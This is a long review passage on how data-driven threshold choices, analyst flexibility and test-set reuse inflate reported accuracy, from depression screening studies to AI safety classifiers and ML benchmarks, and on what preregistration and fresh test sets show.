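Skewed distributions gave about the same average bias as bell curves, but results varied between distributions of the same type. With one skewed distribution, 60% of studies overstated sensitivity by more than 5 points, while with another from the same family, 35% did. The bias shrank as true accuracy approached 100%, because there was less room to overstate it.

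Leeflang tested several ways of correcting the estimates without collecting more data. One assumed that scores follow a bell curve and calculated accuracy from their mean and spread. It worked very well when the assumption held, giving 85% when the true value was 84%. When the true distribution was skewed, it put sensitivity 2 to 13 points too low, which was sometimes worse than no correction. Leave-one-out cross-validation was safer. It sets aside one patient, finds the best cutoff for the rest, uses it to classify that patient, and repeats this for everyone. Its sensitivity estimates ranged from 2 points too low to 4 too high, but its specificity estimates were 1 to 5 points too low. Smoothing the ROC curve before choosing a cutoff kept both measures within about 4 points of the truth.

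As a rule of thumb, Leeflang suggests having at least 100 people with the disease and 100 without before choosing a cutoff from the data. This standard is fairly lenient, since sensitivity was still more than 5 points too high in 27% of studies of that size. With a cutoff fixed in advance, chance alone would overstate sensitivity by that much in about 7% of studies.

### How common the practice is

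*'Optimal' cutoff selection in studies of depression screening tool accuracy* (Brehaut, Neupane and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 212 studies of three depression questionnaires. In 172 of them, researchers looked for a best cutoff, and 131 (76%) found one that differed from the standard. Fifty-three studies went on to recommend a non-standard cutoff. Of the 147 studies that described how they chose a cutoff, only 23 gave any reason for their method. Four studies had a written protocol that specified a method, and none used it.

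Chance would produce a figure close to 76%, so the 76% doesn't show that different groups of patients need different cutoffs. In the PHQ-9 resampling, where every sample came from the same population, 83% of samples of 100 and 67% of samples of 1,000 missed the best cutoff. The 172 studies had a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. Some populations may well need their own cutoff, but studies this small can't show which ones.

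Choosing a cutoff from the data seems to inflate published results as well as simulated ones, though the evidence is thin. Leeflang found five systematic reviews that included both studies that chose their cutoff this way and studies that specified it beforehand. The diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number, was 1.71 times as high in the studies with data-driven cutoffs (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.82). If a pre-specified cutoff gave 84% for both sensitivity and specificity, this ratio would correspond to 87.4% for a data-driven one, and the confidence interval would correspond to anything from 84.3% to about 90%.

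The comparison also relies on researchers' own accounts of when they chose the cutoff, which may be inaccurate. *Selective Cutoff Reporting in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2017) describes a review of a blood test for clots in which 76 analyses reported cutoffs chosen in advance, yet those cutoffs ranged from 40 to 1,000 nanograms per millilitre. Some of them were probably not chosen in advance. Such mislabelling would make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

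### When studies report only their best cutoffs

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to average out the luck in each, but this fails if the studies report only the cutoffs that gave favorable results. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues showed how this happens by obtaining the raw data for 13 of the 16 eligible studies in a published meta-analysis of the PHQ-9, with 4,589 patients. Eleven of the 13 had published results for the standard cutoff of 10, but only three to six had done so for any other cutoff. The researchers then estimated sensitivity from the published results and again from all the data.

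| Cutoff | Sensitivity, published results only | Sensitivity, all data |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 85% | 97% |
| 8 | 79% | 93% |
| 9 | 78% | 89% |
| 10 | 85% | 87% |
| 11 | 92% | 83% |
| 12 | 82% | 77% |
| 13 | 82% | 67% |

In the published results, sensitivity rises from 78% at a cutoff of 9 to 92% at 11. Sensitivity cannot rise with the cutoff in a fixed group of patients, because anyone who scores at least 11 also scores at least 9. It rose here because different studies supplied the figures for different cutoffs. Studies in which the questionnaire missed many depressed patients at 10 had a lower best cutoff and tended to report results for 10 and below. Studies in which it caught nearly all of them at 10 usually had a higher best cutoff and tended to report results for 10 and above. The published figures for low cutoffs therefore came largely from studies in which the questionnaire had done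 badly, and those for high cutoffs from studies in which it had done well. Specificity differed by no more than a percentage point between the two analyses.

The best cutoff appeared to be 11 in the published results but was 10 when all the data were combined. The practice also hid how much the studies disagreed. Sensitivity varied widely between studies at a cutoff of 10. It varied much less at each study's own best cutoff, but those cutoffs ranged from 5 to 15, so these results don't help a doctor who has to use a single cutoff.

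The standard cutoff is based on weak evidence, since it comes from the questionnaire's first study, which had only 41 depressed patients. But it doesn't bias the accuracy figures of later studies, because their data weren't used to choose it.

A larger follow-up, *Selective cutoff reporting in studies* (Neupane and colleagues, 2021), found the same pattern in 30 PHQ-9 studies. Published results understated sensitivity by a median of 6 points at cutoffs below 10 and overstated it by 7 at cutoffs above 10. In 19 studies of the Edinburgh scale, published sensitivity was unbiased at cutoffs below 10 but 14 points too high at cutoffs above 13. Publishing accuracy at every cutoff would prevent this bias.

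### From patients to prompts

A safety team that tunes a threshold on 10 harmful prompts and 90 harmless ones is in much the same position as a PHQ-9 study of 100 people, so a reasonable guess is that its measured sensitivity is several percentage points too high. The excess could be larger, because the resampled participants were separate people drawn at random, whereas 50 harmful prompts may be rewordings of five attacks and provide little more information than those five would. The problem with meta-analysis also applies here, since anyone who compares safety classifiers using whichever thresholds their developers chose to publish could get a ranking as distorted as the published PHQ-9 results.

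The size of the excess is harder to transfer, because it depends partly on how the scores are spread. PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, and the scores of depressed and non-depressed people overlap a good deal. If a classifier instead gives almost every prompt a score close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold through the middle changes few decisions and leaves little to overfit. None of the distributions that Leeflang simulated had that shape. A very accurate classifier also has little room for inflation in percentage points, but points can be misleading near 100%. If a developer claims 99% sensitivity and the true figure is 98%, twice as many attacks get through as claimed.

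The medical results are least useful at very low false positive rates. At a cutoff of 8, the PHQ-9 flags 18% of people without depression. That may be tolerable when a clinician follows up each positive result, but few people would use a chatbot that refused 18% of ordinary requests. Safety teams often aim for a false positive rate of 1% or less. An error of one percentage point in specificity looks negligible in the PHQ-9 study, but it would double a false positive rate of 1%.

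The bias also moves to the false positive rate when a team sets its threshold using only harmless prompts, so as to flag 1% of them. The measured rate then tends to be too low, as in the earlier example with 100 harmless prompts. The measured sensitivity at that threshold is unbiased because the harmful prompts had no influence on the choice.

Searching for the best-fitting threshold may also be less accurate when the right threshold is far out in the tail. Porthun and Wienke (2025), in *Comparison of multivariable methods for determining cutpoints of biomarkers*, simulated 81,000 sets of survival data with a known true cutpoint. Every method they tried tended to place the cutpoint too close to the median, and the error was larger when the true cutpoint was far from the median. They measured where the cutpoint landed, not how accurate it appeared, so the result is only suggestive for safety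 classifiers.

Finally, none of these figures allow for attackers who adapt, since patients don't usually adjust their answers to score just below a cutoff.

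## Analysts' choices and preregistration: experiments and records

The cutoff is only one of the choices, known as researcher degrees of freedom, that can affect a published figure. Experiments with simulated data, human analysts and language models have measured how much the other choices can change a result. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers make a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, measures, thresholds and analyses before the results exist. There is less evidence that preregistration works than that the problem exists.

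### Four common freedoms

Simmons and colleagues simulated a psychologist who compares two groups of 20 people when there is no real difference between them. With a single planned test at the usual 5% level, the psychologist gets a false positive 5% of the time. They then gave the psychologist up to four common freedoms and counted how many of 15,000 simulated samples had a significant result in at least one of the permitted analyses.

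| What the psychologist is free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the planned test | 5% |
| A. Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| B. Add 10 people per group if the first test isn't significant | 7.7% |
| C. Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| D. Run three groups and drop any one of them, or none | 12.6% |
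| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

None of the four freedoms alone raises the false-positive rate above 13%. Together they raise it much more, because the options multiply. Three versions of the outcome, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four ways of comparing the groups make 72 possible analyses. Even at the stricter 1% significance level, the four freedoms together produce false positives 21.5% of the time.

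Collecting more data until the result is significant raises the false positive rate, though it may look like the most innocent of these freedoms. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted they had looked at interim results before deciding when to stop. In the simulation, a researcher tests for significance with 10 people per group, then again each time one more person is added to each group, and stops at significance or at 50 per group. This procedure gives a false positive 22% of the time.

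Simmons and colleagues also used these freedoms in a real experiment with 20 students. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who heard a different song (p = 0.040). A song can't change anyone's date of birth, so the finding must be false.

The 61% applies to a psychologist who tries every option these four freedoms allow and reports any success. It is an upper limit for the four freedoms and doesn't measure what a typical researcher does.

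### Twenty-nine teams and one question

Real analysts also reach different answers when they aren't looking for any particular one. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams used the same records of 2,053 players and 3,147 referees, but each chose its own statistical method and control variables. They then commented on each other's methods without seeing the results, and could change their own approach before a second round, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*.

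The final estimates of the odds ratio ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where a ratio of 1 would mean that skin tone makes no difference. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences, and the teams' ratings of each other's work didn't account for them either.

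Each team reported the analysis it thought best, so none of this is inflation yet. It would be if one researcher could choose among all 29 results and published the odds ratio of 2.93. Nobody knows the true odds ratio, so we can't tell how wrong that figure would be, but it is far from the median. The direction of the effect was more stable than its size, since no team found a significant effect in favour of players with dark skin.

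### Labels from language models

Social scientists now often use a language model to label thousands of texts and then run statistical tests on the labels. Safety teams do much the same when they use a language model to classify replies as harmful. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often relying on such labels leads to a wrong conclusion.

The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets that already had reliable labels, mostly from human annotators. Eighteen models labelled the same texts, using five to seven different prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran every test with the original labels and again with each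 set of model labels, and counted a conclusion based on model labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on the original labels.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
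| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. Random labels produce far fewer false positives than GPT-4o. Random errors fall equally on both groups of texts, so they hide real differences but rarely create false ones. A language model's errors, however, can follow a pattern. If a model tends to label any mention of taxes as right-wing, whichever party mentions taxes more often will look more right-wing than it is.

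Those rates apply to a researcher who picks a model and a prompt at random. A researcher who searches for a combination that gives a desired result can produce errors much more often. Each task had at least 90 combinations of model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination produced a false positive. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, a search could still produce a false positive 69.7% of the time.

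High accuracy doesn't prevent this. On one task, some combinations had F1 scores of 93% and still gave the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses. An accuracy figure reflects how many errors there are but doesn't show whether they are more common in one of the groups being compared.

These error rates probably overstate the problem somewhat. "No real effect" here means that the test on the original labels gave a p-value above 0.05, and those labels are only a sample. When that p-value was just above 0.05, false positives approached 70%, and many of these may be disagreements over borderline cases. But error rates also stayed high far from the threshold. The models are also old, and larger ones made fewer mistakes, so current models may well do better. The gains were slowing, though, and going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's overall risk by only five percentage points.

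Human labels offered the best protection against false positives. Tests on 100 human labels alone had a false positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when human and model labels were mixed without correction. Statistical corrections for the model's errors reduced false positives to the nominal level but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues also recommend preregistering every model and prompt and reporting all the results, so that researchers can't select which ones to report.

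### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known evidence that committing to an analysis in advance changes results comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the main result a trial is meant to measure. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8%) did.

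None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, while all the later ones had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000. Registration required investigators to declare their primary outcome. Before that, they could measure several outcomes and call the most successful one primary.

Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 registered trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have announced a success. That is almost exactly the earlier share, which suggests that this freedom had mattered in the earlier trials.

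Still, this compares two periods, and much else changed between them. Kaplan and Irvin could dismiss some alternative explanations. The later trials didn't compare treatments with stronger alternatives, since 64% of them used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. A lack of commercial interest doesn't explain the drop either, because drug companies supported 23 of the 25 later trials with money or medicines. But routine care for heart patients had improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin conclude that they can't call the link causal.

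The earlier and later trials in their list also differed in what they measured. By a rough count, the primary outcome was an intermediate sign of disease, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, in 16 of the 30 earlier trials but only 4 of the 25 later ones. The rest measured events such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths, which are harder to prevent than a rise in blood pressure. This difference doesn't explain the drop, because the number of trials reporting a benefit also fell among those that measured events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

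Eighteen of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, so they can't have registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before they began. Registering partway through a trial still prevents investigators from choosing an outcome to fit the results, but only if they haven't seen any results by then.

### Registered reports

Psychology has a stricter form of preregistration, the registered report, in which the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology articles that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and in 44% of the registered reports.

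This gap is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure the effect of fixing an analysis in advance, because journals also guarantee to publish registered reports whatever the result. Even if every ordinary researcher followed a plan exactly, published articles would still show far more positive results than registered reports if journals rejected most studies that found nothing. Authors also choose which format to use, and they may prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt, such as someone else's surprising finding. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both could plausibly explain the gap, but their data can't separate the two.

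Martin Johnson, a parapsychologist, introduced an early version of registered reports at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s, before psychology's replication crisis. *Registered reports*, a retrospective analysis of 17 years of that journal, offers what it calls circumstantial evidence that the format reduced questionable research practices, though this comparison is also observational.

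Ordinary preregistration, without a promise of publication, has a less impressive record. Vaccaro argues that the early evidence is encouraging because preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. But when psychologists matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, they found no robust difference in the share of positive results or in effect sizes. The preregistered studies had larger samples, which make real effects easier to detect, so additional true positives could have masked a fall in false positives. Many of the plans may also have been too loose to constrain the analysis much.

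A clean test would assign researchers at random to preregister or not, and then compare their results. None of these studies did that.

### Registering before the model exists

Preregistration protects against selection because the data don't exist when the researcher commits to a plan. That protection is lost when the data come from a language model the researcher can already query, because they can run the whole experiment, keep the version that worked and register it afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that a researcher develop a procedure on current models and register it, together with a rule for which future models are eligible. The researcher would then run the analysis that counts on the first eligible model released after registration.

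Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which any positive finding would have to be false. In the first, a model read 100 peer reviews from 2020 and decided whether a human or an AI had written each one. The reviews predate the public release of capable chatbots, so the researchers took the true share of AI-written reviews to be 0%. In the second, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, so the second day should have been lower about half the time, and in this sample it was lower in 49% of pairs.

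They gave these tasks to 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 11 configurations. Some configurations nudged the model towards the false finding, for example by describing the supposed diet programme as promising or suggesting that polished prose could be a sign of AI writing. Others only changed how random the model's answers were or gave it ten items at a time.

Thomas and colleagues called a configuration a successful hack if its result was at least 3 percentage points above the true value, which meant at least 3% for the reviews and 53% for the diaries. They then checked whether the same configuration met that threshold on the next model released. If a model gave too few valid answers, they moved on to the one after it.

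| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% | 50% |
| Bar for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Model–configuration pairs with valid answers | 197 | 184 |
| Pairs that reached the bar | 23 | 44 |
| Of these, pairs that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval for that share | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

Most of this was retrospective, but Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had met the threshold on the previous model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, but six of them failed to meet it on Grok 4.20.

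GPT 5.4 had come out shortly before the registration and wasn't on the registered list of pilot models, so using it as the comparison departed from the plan. Thomas and colleagues disclose this. It makes little difference, because five configurations had reached the bar on GPT 5.3 Chat, the latest model on the list, and all five failed on Grok 4.20.

#### What the 3-point bar measures

The study measures whether a percentage crosses a fixed cutoff, although the word "hack" suggests that the researcher has manufactured a statistically significant result. With 100 diary pairs, someone who answered by tossing a coin would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues point out that significance at the 5% level would require 59%, but they chose the lower cutoff so that the study could detect small shifts. Only 2 of the 184 diary results reached 59%, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

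Many of the diary "hacks" were therefore probably luck. Across all models and configurations, 24% of diary results reached the bar. After a hack on one model, the next model reached it 27% of the time. Success on one model barely predicted success on the next, as one would expect if most successes were accidental. In the peer reviews, only 12% of all results reached the bar, but 26% did after a hack, so some of the manipulation seems to have carried over.

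This doesn't count against the protocol, because readers need protection from lucky results as much as from engineered ones. But it means that a headline failure rate of around 73% mainly reflects how seldom any configuration reached the bar, and is weak evidence of how well the protocol would stop an effective manipulation. For the diaries, testing the same model again on 100 new pairs might have worked about as well.

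Thomas and colleagues also tried to defeat their own protocol. When the researcher registered the configuration with the highest result on the current model, or the one that had worked most often so far, at least 60% of hacks still failed. When all the models came from one company, at least half failed, though some of these groups were small. The protocol didn't seem to hide real effects. When they resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a repeat test on the same model did.

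Waiting for a newer model can't replace registration, because the protection comes from committing in advance. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that reached the bar, and a researcher who could search for it would find it. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of only about 10 days for the next release.

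The protocol suits research that uses a language model as an instrument. A company making a claim about one particular model can't substitute a later one, but it could apply the protocol to the model it uses as a judge. It would register the instructions and the pass mark, then score the answers with the first suitable judge model released afterwards.

### Objections to preregistration

Perhaps the most obvious objection to preregistration is that a researcher can explore freely and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro proposes that registrations should disclose how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. A determined liar could still cheat, but would have to make a specific false statement, which is riskier than a vague omission. Researchers could also register many versions privately and reveal only the successful one. Thomas and colleagues reply that some registries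 block near-duplicates or make every registration public after a certain period. Registering a study of a future model is a stronger defence against peeking, because the model's results don't exist yet.

Others worry that researchers can quietly depart from a registered plan and still take credit for having had one. Departures are sometimes sensible, and Vaccaro accepts them when authors disclose and justify them, as Thomas and colleagues did with GPT 5.4. Undisclosed departures are a serious problem because readers will trust the result more than they should, so preregistration only works if someone compares the plan with the paper.

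*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023) reported that new findings held up very well in repeat experiments when laboratories used rigorous methods, including preregistration and large samples. The journal retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the authors hadn't preregistered the analyses behind their main claim, despite stating that they had, and had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The retraction removes prominent evidence for preregistration, but it doesn't show that preregistration fails, because the crucial analyses were never preregistered. It does show that a false claim of preregistration can get past a leading journal's reviewers.

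Another objection is that AI experiments are too cheap to need preregistration. Vaccaro quotes economists who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, and others argue that sharing the code is enough because anyone can then rerun the experiment. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes the problem worse because it removes the main obstacle to trying hundreds of versions. Shared code only lets others repeat the version the researcher picked.

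Both sides have a point, because a rerun can use the same items or fresh ones. Rerunning the same configuration on the same model and items will usually give about the same answer, even if that answer is an artefact. Rerunning it on fresh items tests the claim and measures the inflation directly. If someone did this routinely for every safety claim, preregistration would add much less. Nobody is currently required to do it, and Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers will do it voluntarily.

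Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, make a more fundamental criticism. They think psychology's main problem is weak theory, which preregistration does nothing to fix. A strong theory implies a specific prediction and a specific way to test it, so there is little left to register. When the theory is weak, a registered prediction is little more than a guess, and we learn little if it turns out to be right.

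This argument seems stronger for psychology than for safety measurements. No theory determines whether a filter should block prompts that score above 0.65 or above 0.71, and even a good theory of how the classifier works wouldn't prevent the inflation that comes from choosing between them on the test data. But Szollosi and colleagues are right that registration can't fix a poor measure. A team could register a harm score that misses the most dangerous answers, follow its plan perfectly and get an unbiased estimate of something that doesn't matter.

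Any single plan is also somewhat arbitrary. There are thousands of reasonable combinations of prompt, model and settings, and the registered one may be unusual. Vaccaro suggests preregistering a range of combinations and a rule for summarising them, such as taking the average or the worst case. The worst case is often more useful for safety claims. Researchers can still explore beyond the plan if they label those findings as exploratory.

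Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, cite research in which scientists who had tried preregistration reported more stress and longer projects, but on the whole still recommended it. They note that AI research venues don't require it, and argue that a mandate would need agreement from both the venues and their reviewers.

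## Machine-learning benchmarks tested again on fresh data

Machine-learning researchers seldom preregister. Their safeguard is a held-out test set, which is not used in training. The first measurement on it is unbiased, but thousands of papers may use the same test set over many years, and researchers look at earlier scores before deciding what to try next. In the 2010s, theorists showed how badly this reuse could distort scores. Others then tested old models on fresh data and found much less overfitting than the theory had shown was possible.

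### How a test set wears out

The earlier calculation of how much picking the best of several options inflates a score assumed that the options were fixed before anyone saw a score. In practice, researchers keep a change that raised the score and build on it, so the next model depends on the quirks of the test items. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis.

The basic result comes from *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014). Suppose a researcher uses a test set to answer m questions, such as how accurate each of m models is, and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth. If the researcher fixes all the questions in advance, the number of test items needed is proportional to log(m)/τ², so going from 1,000 questions to a million only doubles it. If each question can depend on earlier answers, and the researcher sees the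 exact average each time, the number needed can grow in proportion to m, so the same increase could multiply it by 1,000.

The test set can be smaller if whoever holds it adds a small random error to each answer, because the researcher then learns less about individual items. The number of items needed grows roughly with √m, where m is the number of questions. A more elaborate method gets close to the log(m) growth that applies when the questions are fixed in advance, but it is too slow for data with many attributes. With a third method, the number of items needed depends mainly on how many times the researcher adapts to the results. Someone who tests 1,000 models in two batches, and looks at the scores only between batches, needs far fewer items than someone who checks the scores after every model.

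Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that using a test set to choose attributes can inflate the accuracy measured on it, even when the data are pure noise. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new records. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same direction in both sets and exceeded a fixed threshold in each. The analyst then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into one classifier, which scored over 63% on the test set.

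For comparison, the best of 10,000 unrelated useless classifiers, all fixed in advance, would score about 52% on 10,000 records. The analyst inflated the score much more by checking attributes one at a time and combining the ones that passed.

Dwork and colleagues also tried a protected test set. If an attribute's training and test results roughly agreed, the analyst saw only the training result. Otherwise, the analyst saw the test result with added noise. This prevented the overfitting. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes did carry information, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

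### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Kaggle, an online platform, runs competitions in which teams predict hidden labels. A public leaderboard shows each team's score on part of the test set, and the rest of the test set decides the final ranking. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described how an entrant could climb the public leaderboard without building a model at all. Their simulation had 12,000 yes-or-no labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. With 1,000 submissions, the attack would go like this:

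1. The entrant submits 1,000 lists of coin-toss answers. Each scores 50%, give or take about 0.8 points.
2. The entrant discards the lists that scored below 50%. The 500 or so that remain are right about 50.6% of the time on the public labels.
3. For each item, the entrant takes a majority vote among the remaining lists.
4. The entrant submits the result. It scores about 61% on the public labels and 50% on the other 8,000.

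Each remaining list matches the right answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these 500 small advantages. Resubmitting the best of the 1,000 lists would score only about 52.6%. With k submissions and n public labels, the excess from voting grows roughly with √(k/n), while the excess from picking the best list grows with √((log k)/n).

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, shows an entrant a new score only if it beats that entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. This hides most of the information used in step 2, because a lucky early score soon becomes hard to beat. The worst possible error grows with the cube root of log(kn)/n, so extra submissions add very little to it. In a practical version, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. In a simulated attack adapted to the Ladder, its score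 stayed within the range expected from chance.

Blum and Hardt also ran the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's because there was little overfitting to prevent. They suggest that people already follow something like the Ladder when they check only whether a new model clearly beats their last one.

### Rebuilding two image benchmarks

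CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled pictures on which researchers had competed for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested existing models on new test sets of 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They built these sets from the same sources as the originals, following the same instructions.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
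|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

On fresh data, accuracy across all models fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed. The ImageNet drop was equal to about five years of progress. It was too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on 10,000 pictures is at most one point.

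#### Overfitting or harder pictures?

Recht and colleagues split the fall in accuracy into an adaptivity gap, caused by tuning models to the old test set; a distribution gap, caused by differences between the old and new pictures; and ordinary sampling error. They attribute most of the fall to the distribution gap. The newest models lost the least accuracy. If tuning had caused the fall, they should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

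This is good evidence against severe overfitting, but it doesn't rule out a milder kind. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could have raised every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the order unchanged. Harder pictures also spread out scores that had been crowded together near 100%, which could hide a small adaptivity gap that grew over time.

The researchers also showed that accuracy depends on which pictures are chosen. At least ten paid workers looked at each candidate picture and said whether it showed the object it was meant to show. When the researchers matched the new pictures to the originals by the share of workers who said yes, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. When they required a share of at least 70%, it fell by 3.2 points. When they took the pictures with the highest shares, it rose by 2.1 points. All three sets were correctly labelled,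 but accuracy varied by 14 points between them.

In the matched set, though, workers said yes slightly more often than they did for the original pictures (73% against 71%), so the new pictures should have been no harder. Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the mismatch to selection on a noisy measure. With so few workers per picture, some pictures got a high share of yes answers by luck and were harder than they seemed. Correcting for this accounted for all but about 3.6 of the 11.7 points. Overfitting can explain at most part of that remainder, and other differences between the pictures may explain some of it too.

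### 120 competitions with a second test set

Kaggle allows a cleaner test because it usually splits test sets into public and private parts at random. Any gap between the two scores beyond chance should then come from overfitting rather than harder data. In 2014, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing test data causes overfitting. Five years later, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil, Hardt and colleagues checked this systematically in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, comparing public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

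They found little or no sign of overfitting in most competitions. Even among the top submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the possible effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions usually had an identifiable flaw. In a competition on decoding brain recordings, the organisers had split the data by person instead of at random. Others had very small test sets, such as 400 public and 100 private items, or 209 of each.

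The result is sometimes overstated. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says the study showed that public rankings predict private ones, but Roelofs and colleagues deliberately didn't study rankings. When many teams have nearly equal scores, chance can change their order even without overfitting.

Automated tuning also seems fairly safe, though less so. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches for the best model settings. In about 60% of them, the search never replaced one choice with another that scored better in validation but worse on separate test data.

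None of this helps researchers who have no separate test set. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018), in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, re-examined a published model that predicted civil wars. Its area under the precision–recall curve, a measure suited to rare events, was 0.43 when they calculated it as the original authors had, but 0.07 on later years that the model hadn't seen. The original authors had tuned the model and then reported its performance on its own training data. Changes in civil wars over time may also have lowered the second score, but reporting performance on training data is a much worse mistake than reusing a test set.

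### Rewriting a school maths test

Language models brought a new problem, because their training data may contain the test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked for this in GSM8k, a widely used set of school maths problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from language models, and called the new set GSM1k.

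The researchers took more care than most to check that the new problems were not harder than the GSM8k ones. Annotators tried to pick the new problem out of a group of five and were right 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new ones were no harder for humans. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8k's release also did about equally well on both sets.

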